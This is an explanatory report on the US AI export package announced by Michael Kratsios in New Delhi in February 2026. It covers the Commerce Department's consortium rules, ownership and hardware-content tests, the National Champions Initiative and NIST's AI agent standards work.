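# The American AI export package announced in New Delhi in February 2026

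## What did the United States announce in New Delhi?

The American AI export package is a set of US government measures to persuade other countries to buy and use American artificial intelligence. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, announced it on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It has four parts: the National Champions Initiative, which is meant to bring foreign companies into American AI offers; the US Tech Corps, a volunteer corps; new financing, including a fund at the World Bank; and work on technical standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

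All four support the American AI Exports Program (the programme), which President Donald Trump created by executive order in July 2025 and the Commerce Department runs. Groups of companies put together complete AI systems for foreign buyers. The government promotes the ones it selects and gives them priority access to federal loans, guarantees and insurance.

### The summit and the speech

The New Delhi meeting followed one in Paris a year earlier, where Vice President J.D. Vance had tried to turn the discussion from the dangers of AI to its opportunities. Kratsios returned to that theme in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He said governments had gone from holding summits on AI safety to one on AI action and now one on AI impact. He welcomed the change but suspected it was mostly cosmetic, because he thought too many international forums still approached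 AI with fear. The US delegation also included Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, William Kimmitt, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, and Ambassador Sergio Gor, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Kratsios spent a good part of the speech promoting American AI products. He said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. He also said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them from outside the United States. Citing industry benchmarks that he did not name, he said that American AI services beat their competitors on capability and cost for nearly every application.

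Kratsios justified the package by arguing that the critical bottleneck is adoption, since the technology exists but too few organisations use it. In the United States, he blamed a lack of public trust and unclear regulation. Other developed countries have similar problems, he said, and worry mainly about where their own technology companies will fit. Developing countries also lack both the money for data centres, chips and power and people with the technical skill to deploy AI tools well. As a result, he said, they are falling behind developed economies when it matters most.

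Kratsios gave no measurement of this gap, but his user figures are consistent with a large one. If fewer than 250 million of the billion users are in the United States, which has about 340 million people, the other 750 million or so are spread among nearly 8 billion people elsewhere. Roughly 70 per cent of Americans would then be users, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. But the figures cover only American platforms and group developing countries such as Malawi with rich ones such as Germany, so they give little indication of how far behind developing countries are and don't explain why.

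Kratsios also told the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". He argued that rules should fit local needs and that central bureaucracies would hold back adoption. He said a country would better serve its AI sovereignty, meaning its control over the AI it depends on, by buying the best components now than by trying to build everything at home.

### The AI stack

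What the United States wants to sell is the "AI stack", the layers of equipment, software and services that an AI system needs in order to run. The order that created the programme, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), lists five. Take a health ministry that wants software to read chest X-rays in its district hospitals and flag likely cases of tuberculosis:

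1. Hardware and cloud. The ministry needs servers with specialised chips, storage for the images and a network to carry them. It can put these in its own data centre or rent them from a cloud company.
2. Data systems. Someone has to collect X-rays from machines of different makes, convert them to one format and get radiologists to mark which ones show disease.
3. Models. The AI model learns from the marked images. Given a new X-ray, it puts out an estimate of how likely tuberculosis is.
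4. Security. The ministry has to keep outsiders from stealing patient records or tampering with the model.
5. Applications. This is the program that the doctor sees, which might move urgent cases to the top of the day's list.

A full-stack package is a single offer from a group of companies that covers all five layers. A ministry could also get each layer separately, for example by renting American cloud services, downloading a Chinese model for free and hiring a local firm to write the application. The order calls for complete packages, apparently because one of the aims in its policy section is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. A ministry that buys all five layers together leaves fewer opportunities for Chinese suppliers.

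Official descriptions of the stack vary slightly. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes the White House's earlier list as hardware, models, software, applications and standards. The order omits standards but has separate layers for data and security. Neither list includes electricity, although Kratsios named power production among the stack's main costs. Applicants to the programme need only explain, at a high level, who will build, own and operate the data centres "and associated infrastructure".

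### Where the programme came from

The programme goes back to an order Trump signed in January 2025, in the first weeks of his second term. He made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to produce an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). They published America's AI Action Plan that July. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships, and exports fall under the third. Under the plan, federal agencies were to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for US allies, as MeriTalk reported.

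Trump turned that passage into instructions on 23 July 2025, when he signed the export order, number 14320. The order gave Commerce the main job and the only deadlines. The department had 90 days, until 21 October 2025, to set up the programme. It also had to issue a public call for proposals, which companies had at most 90 days to answer. Each proposal had to cover the five layers, name its target countries, list the federal help it wanted and comply with US export controls. Commerce chooses among the proposals after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and Kratsios's office.

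The order put the Secretary of State in charge of coordination, as chair of the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, an interagency body that President Biden had set up in 2024. It set no deadlines for the State Department. The department was to write a single government strategy for exporting American AI and American standards, get diplomats, technical experts and lenders to support the selected packages, and look for foreign regulations that put American sellers at a disadvantage. It was also to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" conditions for regulation, data and infrastructure.

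This last task is in tension with the speech, in which Kratsios promised an AI ecosystem that would work with local technologies and languages "rather than imposing global standards". The order's opening section sets the goal that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". The two can be reconciled by emphasizing the word "imposing", since the order provides for help and persuasion and has no means of compelling a foreign government. Still, the administration that rejected global governance in New Delhi has given a department the job of influencing how other countries govern AI.

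Finally, the order told the finance agencies to use their existing tools for the selected packages as far as the law allows. Three agencies matter most. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) lends to foreign buyers of American goods and guarantees or insures such sales. The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) finances and insures private projects in developing countries. The US Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies and technical assistance. The order gave them no new money. It applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", so they had to work within budgets and lending limits set by Congress.

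### The four announcements

Kratsios presented the package seven months after the order, and each part of it answers one of the obstacles in his speech.

- The National Champions Initiative addresses the worry about domestic industry. The Commerce Department will bring leading AI companies from partner countries into the American packages for those countries. Kratsios said that no country should have to choose between completing the stack and developing AI of its own.
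- The US Tech Corps addresses the shortage of skill. It is a new branch of the Peace Corps, the US agency that sends volunteers abroad, and its members are to help buyers put AI to work in public services such as schools and health offices. MeriTalk reported a plan for up to 5,000 volunteers and advisers over five years; the official name is now the US Tech Prosperity Corps.
- The new financing addresses the shortage of money. The Treasury Department is launching a fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to AI adoption, and EXIM and DFC have new AI programmes.
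- The AI Agent Standards Initiative addresses the lack of trust. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department, leads it through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The two official accounts of the financing do not match. Besides EXIM, DFC and the World Bank fund, Kratsios named the Trade and Development Agency and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, which gives grants to poorer countries. The White House release lists the State Department and the Small Business Administration instead of those two. Neither account gives a total for the financing.

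Some of the package announced that Friday was not new. The State Department had announced a $200 million programme for AI smartphones in the Indo-Pacific the day before, and NIST had launched the standards initiative that Tuesday. The speech brought together work already under way at several agencies and tied it to the export programme.

### Why official documents now say "Super Intelligence"

Some of these names have changed since February. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents but exempts old rules, contracts and grants. The order also gave Kratsios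 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. It changes only the vocabulary, because it defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The official term therefore does not have the usual meaning of "superintelligence", a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human intelligence. The programme is now officially the American SI Exports Program, and CAISI uses the name "CAISSI", for example in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Usage remains uneven, and Giella found both terms side by side on the State Department's website.

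### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The standards initiative is the smallest part of the package and the furthest from a sale. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published on 17 February 2026, explains the reasons for it. Agents can already work for hours without supervision, write and debug code, manage email and shop. To be useful, they need access to other systems and other people's data. An agent that books follow-up scans for the hospital patients above would need access to one company's records system and another company's calendar. If every vendor handles such access differently, or if hospitals do not trust agents with it, adoption stalls.

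The White House made the connection to the export programme, which NIST did not mention in that announcement. A commercial link is plausible. If foreign hospitals and banks build their systems around protocols that American companies helped to write, American agents will fit into them from the start. NIST writes of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

The work has three pillars, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out:

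- Industry-led standards. NIST brings companies together, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can turn into standards. It also works with other agencies to keep up American leadership in international standards bodies.
- Open protocols. NIST looks for barriers that keep agents from different makers from working together. The National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, pays for the development and security of open-source software in this area.
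- Research on security and identity. NIST studies how an agent can prove what it is and for whom it acts, and develops security tests that should also let buyers compare products.

The initiative began with NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which dates from 8 January, six weeks before the New Delhi speech and before the initiative had a name. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam's *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026), the request drew more than 80 substantive comments. NIST's own summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), followed in May. It found wide agreement that agents bring new kinds of security threat and that worry about these threats is holding back adoption. Most commenters thought that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need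 adapting. They wanted the government to provide practical guidance, help with sharing information, and promote standards. Most people who answer such a request have a stake in the subject, so the agreement is better evidence of the industry's views than of those of the public, whose confidence Kratsios wants to win.

A second set of questions concerned identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST asked companies how agents differ from other software, how an organisation might identify them, and which existing standards could be adapted. The comments informed the most detailed guidance so far, *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by NIST identity specialists Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo.

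Fisher and Galluzzo complain that people are deploying agents with habits that security experts have spent decades trying to eliminate. People commonly give an agent their own password, which makes it impossible to tell from the logs whether the person or the agent did something. This is a serious problem in payments or medical records. People also give agents permanent access keys, which anyone who finds them in a configuration file can use. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identity, tied to the person or organisation it works for, with narrow permissions that soon expire. Companies can do much of this today with existing protocols such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a user delegate limited access without sharing a password. Consumer uses are harder, because a business often cannot tell a customer from the customer's agent. Fisher and Galluzzo are also wary of requiring human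 approval for every step, because people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

Readers raised fair objections beneath the post. Permission granted at the start is a poor guide to what an agent does after it switches tools or passes the job to another agent. A commenter from Atsign, which makes an identity system for agents, doubted that guidance could fix the problem at all, because people take these shortcuts to get an agent running as fast as possible. The commenter argued that the safe way therefore has to become the easy way. Fisher and Galluzzo make much the same point about consumers, and a blog post can do little about this problem.

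A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), came out on 27 October, and NIST plans an online resource hub and formal publications on the same subject. It has also published work on related problems. In September it finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that let software into an account (NIST, 2026). *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October NIST and two federal security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that go rogue. In November NIST released the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026), and it plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents as a result. None of these documents is a standard that a maker of agents could build to. Standards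 often take years to develop, so ten months is a short time, but a foreign buyer choosing an American package in December 2026 would have got little from the initiative beyond advice.

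## How does a package of American AI get government backing?

In April 2026 the Commerce Department published rules on who may offer a package, what it must contain and what the government may do for it. The rules are in a Federal Register notice, *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). The notice comes from the International Trade Administration (ITA), the part of Commerce that promotes American exports and runs the programme.

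A group of companies, called a consortium, submits a proposal to the Commerce Department. The department checks that the proposal is complete, consults other departments and decides whether backing the package would serve the national interest. If so, it designates the package, which means adding it to a list of packages that US officials promote abroad. The companies get no contract or money at this point. They still have to find a foreign customer, and the customer has to find a way to pay.

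The notice covers only pre-set consortia, standing groups that offer a full-stack package without a named buyer. The Department of Commerce calls their packages its "menu" for foreign customers. When it announced the call on 16 March, the department also described on-demand consortia, which form around a specific foreign deal, but postponed the rules for them (Department of Commerce, 2026).

### Who may apply

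The Commerce Department took proposals from consortia from 1 April to 30 June 2026. It set no minimum or maximum number of members and required no particular legal structure. A company can supply several layers and belong to several consortia at once. But the company that supplies the largest share of a layer, by value, must be a member of the consortium. Without this rule, an American company could put its name on a package while a company outside the consortium supplied most of it.

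One company can therefore supply much of the stack. Salesforce, which sells business software, leads one of the packages that Commerce designated in November. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reported that the package runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture and AI agent platform, and uses models from both Salesforce and other developers.

A US company called the anchor member leads each consortium, files its proposal and deals with the Commerce Department. The anchor must affirm that it has sold products or services abroad and can manage delivery in several countries, so a start-up with no foreign customers would need a more established company to lead. The anchor must have its legal home and main place of business in the United States. It can't be a subsidiary of a foreign company, so the American arm of a German software company could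 join a consortium but not lead one.

Foreign companies can be ordinary members. They face no US ownership test in the data, security and application layers, so a French security firm and an Indian medical software developer could together supply two of the five layers. Commerce is stricter about hardware and models, though it can make exceptions for a buyer country's own companies under the National Champions Initiative.

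### Companies from countries of concern

Under the strictest rule, a consortium may not include a company whose legal home or main place of business is in a "country of concern", or one in which such a country, its firms or its citizens hold a controlling majority stake. Commerce takes the term from the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law. Its notice names no countries, but China matters most here. The rule applies to members, subcontractors and local implementation partners, which are the firms in the buyer's country that install the system, train staff and maintain it.

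Commerce may have trouble enforcing its ban on certain companies because it doesn't always ask who is in a package. Applicants have to describe their two largest outside suppliers in some layers, but they generally don't have to name subcontractors or local partners unless the names affect the hardware calculation. In a country where Chinese-owned firms do much of the telecoms and data-centre work, the anchor would have to check the ownership of its local partners itself.

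Hardware is the one layer where Commerce seems to expect some Chinese products. Applicants must disclose any hardware product or service from a company tied to a country of concern, whether or not that company is a member. Because such a company can't be a member or a subcontractor, the rule is presumably meant for parts the consortium buys, such as cables or power supplies.

### Who owns the model

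For the model layer, Commerce looks at the company that owns the intellectual property. US people or companies must own and control at least 51 per cent of that company. No country of concern, and no company or citizen of one, may own or control it through a voting or ownership interest. The rules for the other layers include the word "majority", but this one does not, so a smaller stake could exclude a developer.

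An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may come from a foreign developer if a company that passes both ownership tests deploys, adapts and secures the model and supports the customer. For example, an American company could build a package on an open-weight model from the French developer Mistral. It could not use one from Alibaba or any other Chinese developer, although the health ministry that wanted to screen chest X-rays could download the same model for free.

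The notice has no explicit rule for a model that an American company makes by further training a Chinese open-weight model. Either the American company or the Chinese one could arguably count as the developer. Developers often build on each other's open-weight models, so Commerce will probably have to settle this.

### How much of the hardware must be American

Commerce will presume that a package meets the US-content part of the national interest test if the consortium shows, "through reasonable efforts", that US content makes up at least 51 per cent of the value of its hardware layer. US content means value from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and services associated with the manufacturing.

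Here is a hypothetical example with invented figures. A consortium offers a health ministry a data centre with $100 million of hardware:

| Item | Price | US content |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in Taiwan | $50 million | $0 |
| Servers assembled in Texas, partly from imported parts | $20 million | $15 million |
| Networking equipment | $10 million | $8 million |
| Storage | $10 million | $6 million |
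| Cooling systems | $10 million | $9 million |
| Total | $100 million | $38 million |

The US share is $38 million out of $100 million, or 38 per cent. That is $13 million short of the 51 per cent mark, even though most of the equipment other than the chips is American. If a factory in the United States could supply the same chips, and their whole price counted as US content, the consortium could close the gap by switching $13 million worth, about a quarter of its chips.

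The zero in the first row is the strict reading, and an applicant would probably contest it. Companies such as Nvidia design their chips in the United States and have many of them made in Taiwan, and a good part of the price pays for the design. If Commerce accepted $20 million of the $50 million as an American input, the US share would rise to 58 per cent and the package would pass. The notice doesn't specify whether design counts, or how to treat cloud services, which also belong to the hardware layer, when a consortium rents out computing power instead of selling chips. Since chips are usually the most expensive part of an AI data centre, these questions could decide whether many packages pass.

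If a package falls below 51 per cent, Commerce may ask the consortium to adjust it, for instance by using more American parts, or may designate it as it stands. The notice is inconsistent about how easily Commerce can do the latter. The section on content makes the hardware test a requirement, with case-by-case exceptions of the kind that Commerce can make for foreign champions. Under the section on decisions, a proposal below the threshold "is not automatically disqualified", and one that reaches it has no automatic right to designation. The second passage would let Commerce approve the 38 per cent package if it likes the rest of the proposal.

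### What goes into a proposal

Besides what Trump's order already required, a consortium has to list its members and explain how the package would serve the order's goals. It must describe its privacy and security measures and say which American or comparable cybersecurity standards they meet. It must also identify anything that might raise an export-control problem, such as a sensitive product, destination or use, and describe how it makes sure it follows the law.

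The consortium has to identify its foreign competitors in its target countries or regions and argue that its offer would advance American interests there. The Commerce Department considers a case stronger if there is demonstrated demand and if US involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. But it can designate a package for any foreign market.

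Letters of intent from buyers and plans for training local workers and supplying energy and telecoms are all optional. That seems lenient, because Kratsios named skills and power among the things that developing countries lack. A consortium could win designation with a package for a country that has no interested customers and lacks the electricity to run it. But a standing offer can't include a detailed power plan for a site that nobody has chosen. Much of the practical work therefore comes after designation.

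### How Commerce decides

Proposals go first to the National AI Center in San Francisco. The International Trade Administration's *National AI Center* page describes it as the "primary national gateway" for American AI companies seeking government help with exports. Its export specialists work with colleagues in other American cities and commercial officers abroad to connect companies with foreign buyers. The centre opened in March 2026, and in July a Commerce official said it would also help federal agencies find and evaluate commercial AI, MeriTalk reported. By early October the agency's page used the centre's new name, *National SI Center* (2026).

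Commerce first checks whether a proposal is complete and can ask for clarification. The notice allows 14 business days for this in one place and 14 days in another. Once a proposal is complete, Commerce "intends" to decide within 60 calendar days.

Commerce seems to have missed that target. Even a proposal filed on the last day, 30 June, should have had a decision by about 20 September if Commerce found it complete on time. Commerce announced its first designations, 33 packages from 78 applications, about eight weeks later, on 16 November. Requests for clarification might explain some of the delay, and Commerce may have told some companies privately before then. But the programme is meant to help American companies move faster than Chinese ones, and a consortium that applied in April could have waited seven months.

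The decision itself is a "national interest determination" by the Secretary of Commerce. The International Trade Administration lists four things that the department will consider:

- whether the proposal follows the programme's rules;
- whether it could advance the goals of the order, such as reducing dependence on America's adversaries;
- how it handles national security risks, including who will use the technology and for what;
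- whether its cybersecurity is sound and in line with American standards, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

Commerce will designate any proposal it finds to be in the national interest, with no cap on the number of packages. It will not rank proposals or add up points, and it may weigh the four factors differently from case to case. A consortium that fails may revise its proposal and try again.

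Software for clinics in Malawi and a huge data centre in the Gulf carry very different risks, so a single scoring formula would suit at least one of them badly. But without a formula, applicants can't tell in advance how close they are to passing, and outsiders can't check afterwards whether Commerce treated similar proposals alike. The notice commits Commerce to notifying unsuccessful applicants, but not to giving them reasons. These rules would do little to stop an administration from favouring friendly companies, although nothing in the notice suggests that this has happened.

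Commerce's International Trade Administration (ITA) exists to increase American exports, but it now also runs a review that is partly about national security, and these two jobs can conflict. Consulting other departments should help. It should also help that designation doesn't replace an export licence, the government permission a company needs to send a controlled item to a given country or user.

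Designation means that the US government, working mostly from the companies' own documents, thinks selling the package abroad would be good for the United States. A foreign ministry would be wrong to read it as a mark of quality, because the notice does not provide for testing the products. Price is also not one of the four considerations.

### What designation brings

A designated package gets "one or more" of four benefits, when US officials judge that this is in the country's interest:

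- Advocacy. Officials introduce the companies to foreign governments and may speak up for them when they compete for a contract.
- Promotion. The companies can present their package at the programme's events.
- Licensing. The government may give priority to reviewing export licence applications linked to a deal.
- Financing referrals. Commerce gives priority to passing requests on to federal lenders and insurers.

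The International Trade Administration says designation does not guarantee several things, including an export licence, financing, insurance, technical assistance, any particular form of advocacy or a sale. Commerce can also support a rival consortium, or an American company outside the programme, for the same opportunity. Members get no immunity from antitrust law, which matters because some of them normally compete with each other, and they pay their own application costs.

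The Department of Commerce advertises on its *AI Consortia* page that designated consortia "receive priority access to federal financing". The notice offers them only "priority routing" for referrals, and each lender applies its own legal limits and lending standards. A referral might get a request to the right official sooner, but it doesn't make a weak project creditworthy, and a company with a strong project could approach EXIM or DFC without one.

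Faster licensing is probably worth more, at least to companies that sell advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that writes and enforces export controls, reviews the licence applications. A customer who has built a data centre and is paying for power loses money every week that the chips don't arrive, and may buy elsewhere if the delay is long. But a consortium gains nothing from faster licensing if its products need no licence for the country in question, or if BIS was going to refuse the licence anyway. Priority is also worth less the more companies have it, and there is no cap on the number of designations.

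Advocacy is the hardest benefit to value because American ambassadors and commercial officers already promote American companies. In its launch release of 1 April, the Department of Commerce (2026) said that the programme complements its existing services, including the Advocacy Center, which supports American bidders for foreign government contracts. Microsoft, which leads one of the designated groups, hardly needs introductions to foreign ministries, but they might help a smaller specialist in data labelling or hospital software, especially in a country where it has no office.

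### What companies asked for

Commerce consulted the public before it wrote these rules. It announced the programme on 21 October 2025, the order's deadline, as the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* page shows, but it wasn't yet ready to take proposals. A week later it published a request for information in the Federal Register, with 28 questions about how the programme should work. The request drew 238 comments, and the call for proposals opened about five months after the request was published.

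Many of the eventual rules were already there as ideas in the questions:

| Idea in the October 2025 questions | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make each consortium name a lead company | Adopted, as the anchor member |
| Set a minimum number of members | Rejected |
| Encourage modular offers | Adopted in part: pre-set groups need all five layers, on-demand groups do not |
| Admit a country's "national champion" | Adopted, with exceptions from the hardware and model rules case by case |
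| Certify "trusted partner" countries or companies | Absent from the April notice |
| Open the programme to companies outside a consortium | Not adopted, though Commerce can still help them by other means |
| Choose between more and fewer consortia | No cap |

It is hard to say how much the commenters achieved, because Commerce had thought of anchor members and national champions before it read any comments, and the April notice doesn't discuss the responses. But a few requests can be compared with what happened later.

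Comments were due on 28 November, but on 17 November Commerce granted industry's request for more time. The new deadline was 13 December, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* (2025), a law firm's summary. SEMI (2025), a trade association for the chip industry, filed its response on the last day.

When the programme launched, Nextgov's *New AI export marketplace looks to connect domestic AI firms* (2025) reported that BSA, a trade association for software companies, wanted a "flexible and modular approach". Few software companies make servers, so a strict full-stack rule would force them to find partners for hardware that their customers might not want. In April, BSA got part of what it asked for. A pre-set consortium has to offer all five layers, but a customer may buy only some of them, and Commerce promised to interpret the layers "expansively"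 so that companies could propose products that work in practice.

Rachel Hovde of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Nextgov that Commerce should consider what buyers would use the technology for and where it would end up. In the April notice, Commerce asks about destinations, uses and users, but it accepts preliminary information because a consortium without a customer can't say who its users will be. So the government may back a package before it knows who will run it, and the closer review Hovde wanted has to wait until there is a deal. BIS would then review products that need an export licence, but the notice has no second review for those that don't.

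### Deals without the full stack

On 16 November, Commerce announced that the on-demand consortia it had described in March could apply from 30 November, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). An on-demand consortium needs to supply only the layers that its deal requires.

This addition is odd because Trump's order requires every proposal to include a full-stack package. Commerce could reply that the order's real purpose is to spread American AI, and that selling two layers does more to achieve this than offering five and finding no buyer.

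The change makes commercial sense because few large customers start from nothing. The health ministry may already have servers and a patient records system, and want only a model that reads X-rays and a program for its doctors. A pre-set consortium could sell it just those layers, but only after recruiting partners for the other layers and getting the whole package through review. On-demand groups can skip that. Smaller companies should benefit most, if they can find a buyer.

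The change weakens the case that the programme keeps Chinese suppliers out. A ministry that buys only an American model and application could run them on Chinese servers. Commerce could forbid that as a condition of its support, but neither IANS nor Stan reported whether it will. They also didn't report whether the 51 per cent tests and the bar on companies from countries of concern apply to on-demand deals. If those rules don't apply, a company that fails the pre-set rules might find the on-demand route easier.

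Commerce must also decide which deals to support. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued in June that the administration should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft and not to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. On-demand consortia could help, because officials would be dealing with an actual buyer and could ask whether there is a Chinese bid.

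Much depends on who picks the deals. In March the Department of Commerce wrote of opportunities "identified by the Program", which suggests that officials would look for contests that American companies might lose and then invite bids. The November reports describe companies forming a group around a deal and applying. Companies know their markets better than Commerce does, but they have good reason to submit sales that are nearly complete, because those applications are least likely to be wasted. In April Commerce stated a preference for cases where American involvement could change the buyer's mind, and it could apply that preference to turn such deals down. For pre-set packages, though, the preference is only one of several considerations.

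## What does the National Champions Initiative offer foreign companies?

A complete American AI system could take customers that a country's own AI companies need. Kratsios promised in New Delhi that no country would have to choose between buying such a system and "developing domestic AI". He expected integrating foreign companies to be a critical part of the export programme.

Commerce implemented the initiative in April through a short passage in its call for proposals. A foreign company needs an American anchor member to include it in a proposal, and can't apply directly. The foreign company's permitted role depends on the layer it supplies.

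### Ordinary members and champions

As an ordinary member, a foreign company can supply data systems, security or applications without special permission, unless it is tied to a country of concern. The law firm Pillsbury lists six such countries: Russia, China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Iran, North Korea, Cuba, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro.

An ordinary member can also supply hardware, as long as it isn't the largest supplier. Commerce goes by rank, which can produce odd results. Suppose a Korean company supplies $40 million of a $100 million hardware layer. If one American company supplies $45 million and another $15 million, the Korean company ranks second and needs no exception. If the two American companies supply $30 million each, the Korean company ranks first and needs one, although it sells the same equipment. A consortium could sometimes avoid the problem by buying more through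 a single American member.

Whether a product counts towards the 51 per cent mark for US content depends on where it is manufactured, not on the supplier's nationality. A Korean company with a factory in Texas could therefore help a package reach that mark.

A foreign company must become a National Champion Enterprise to be the largest hardware supplier in a package or to supply models that it owns. The International Trade Administration says that Commerce may allow this "in exceptional cases". Commerce must consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and Kratsios's office, and the Secretary of Commerce must find that the package advances the US national interest with the foreign company included. The anchor has to name the company in its proposal and explain why including it would advance that interest. Even if approved, the company can be a champion only in packages for its home country.

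The exception can exempt a package from the rules on US hardware content and American ownership of models, but the bar on countries of concern still applies to everyone. A Singaporean developer with a Chinese majority owner, for example, could not become Singapore's champion.

Commerce did not define "exceptional" or "home country". The second term could cause problems in Europe. A consortium may aim its package at a regional bloc, but the wording, read literally, would allow a French developer to be a champion only in a package for France. The developer would need another arrangement to supply its model in Germany, even though the two countries share a single market.

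### An Indian model in India and in Kenya

Suppose an Indian-owned company has trained a model to spot tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using images from Indian district hospitals. It keeps the model's weights private and makes its money by selling access. The health ministries of India and Kenya both want such a system, and an American cloud company is putting together a pre-set package for each country.

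| Role for the Indian developer | Package for India | Package for Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Lead the consortium | No | No |
| Prepare the X-ray data or write the program that doctors use | Yes | Yes |
| Supply its private model | Only as a National Champion Enterprise | No |
| Publish the weights and let a US-owned company deploy the model | Yes | Yes |

In the Indian package, the cloud company would name the developer as a proposed champion and make the case for it. If Commerce agreed, the developer could supply the model and keep the ownership and the income. If Commerce refused, the developer could still write the program for doctors, but the program would have to run on someone else's model. The consortium could submit a revised proposal with that change.

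In the Kenyan package, the cloud company can't ask for an exception. The Indian model might suit Kenya well if the X-ray machines and patients in Kenyan district hospitals are more like India's than America's, but the American consortium would have to offer another model.

The notice doesn't make clear whether the anchor could offer the Indian model alongside a larger American one. Commerce defines champions partly as the foreign companies that provide the "highest value" products in the hardware and model layers, which suggests that a minor model might not need an exception. But the ownership test covers "any entity that owns the intellectual property for the model", so a cautious anchor would leave the Indian model out or ask Commerce first.

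The developer could get into the Kenyan package by publishing its model's weights and letting a US-owned company deploy the model. A developer that already gives its models away would lose nothing by doing this, but one that sells access would be giving up its product. The American company would do the paid work on the model, and the developer would have to make its money elsewhere, perhaps from the program that doctors use.

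The Indian company could also qualify by selling at least 51 per cent of itself to Americans and giving them control, because the model rule depends on who owns and controls the developer. Its staff could stay in Bengaluru. Its private model could then go into packages for Kenya or anywhere else, but India would have lost control of one of the companies the initiative is supposed to help.

On-demand consortia may work better, because the Department of Commerce requires them to cover only the layers that a deal needs. The Kenyan ministry could buy the model directly from the Indian developer and ask an American group for the cloud and security layers. The developer would then be outside the consortium and wouldn't need to be a national champion. This works only if Commerce is willing to support a deal in which the model comes from outside the consortium.

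The programme does not stop the Indian company from selling to Kenya without American help, but the company would have to compete with packages that American diplomats are promoting.

### What the Korean chipmakers wanted

South Korea's position differs from India's because its strongest AI companies make hardware. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix are important suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Opens 'AI Export Program' to Foreign Firms* described the April rules as partly a response to the two companies. In December 2025, Samsung told Commerce that American companies would lead the consortia, but that long-standing allies such as Korea and trusted companies such as Samsung would be essential to the programme's success. SK Group, the parent of SK hynix, argued that the programme would need to include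 companies from allied countries in order to offer the best technology in every layer.

It is hard to tell how much influence the comments had, because Commerce had already raised the idea of national champions in its October questions. The comments may have encouraged officials to go ahead with it.

Asia Business Daily reported that both companies might qualify as champions in hardware, but it didn't mention the home-country limit. Under that limit, the status would matter to Samsung only in a package for South Korea, and only if Samsung supplied more of the hardware than anyone else. Most of the value of Samsung's AI memory business comes from parts that go into other companies' AI chips and servers. American consortia can sell those chips and servers in any country without asking Commerce to name Samsung a champion. The Korean companies therefore already had access to the part of the programme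 probably worth most to them.

### How far the rule keeps the promise

On a narrow reading, the rule fits what Kratsios said. He spoke of countries developing *domestic* AI, and a champion can supply the models or the main hardware in its own country's package. He didn't promise to help champions sell to other countries, for example from India to Kenya. Foreign companies can also supply much of the data, security and application layers without an exception.

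The word "exceptional" is harder to reconcile with the speech. If integrating foreign companies is a critical part of the programme, partner governments might reasonably expect integration to be routine. Most governments that want a national AI industry also care about models, and Commerce requires an exception for those. Commerce may intend to grant exceptions freely and have chosen the word so that it can still refuse some. Foreign companies can't tell whether this is the case, because the only criterion Commerce has published is the national interest.

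One argument for strict limits is that American taxpayers back the federal lenders and fund the diplomats who promote these packages. The order that created the programme is meant to "secure our continued technological dominance", as quoted by CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. If champions could be included in packages for third countries, American officials might end up promoting an Indian model in Nairobi in competition with one from OpenAI or Google. Congress and the American companies would have good reason to object.

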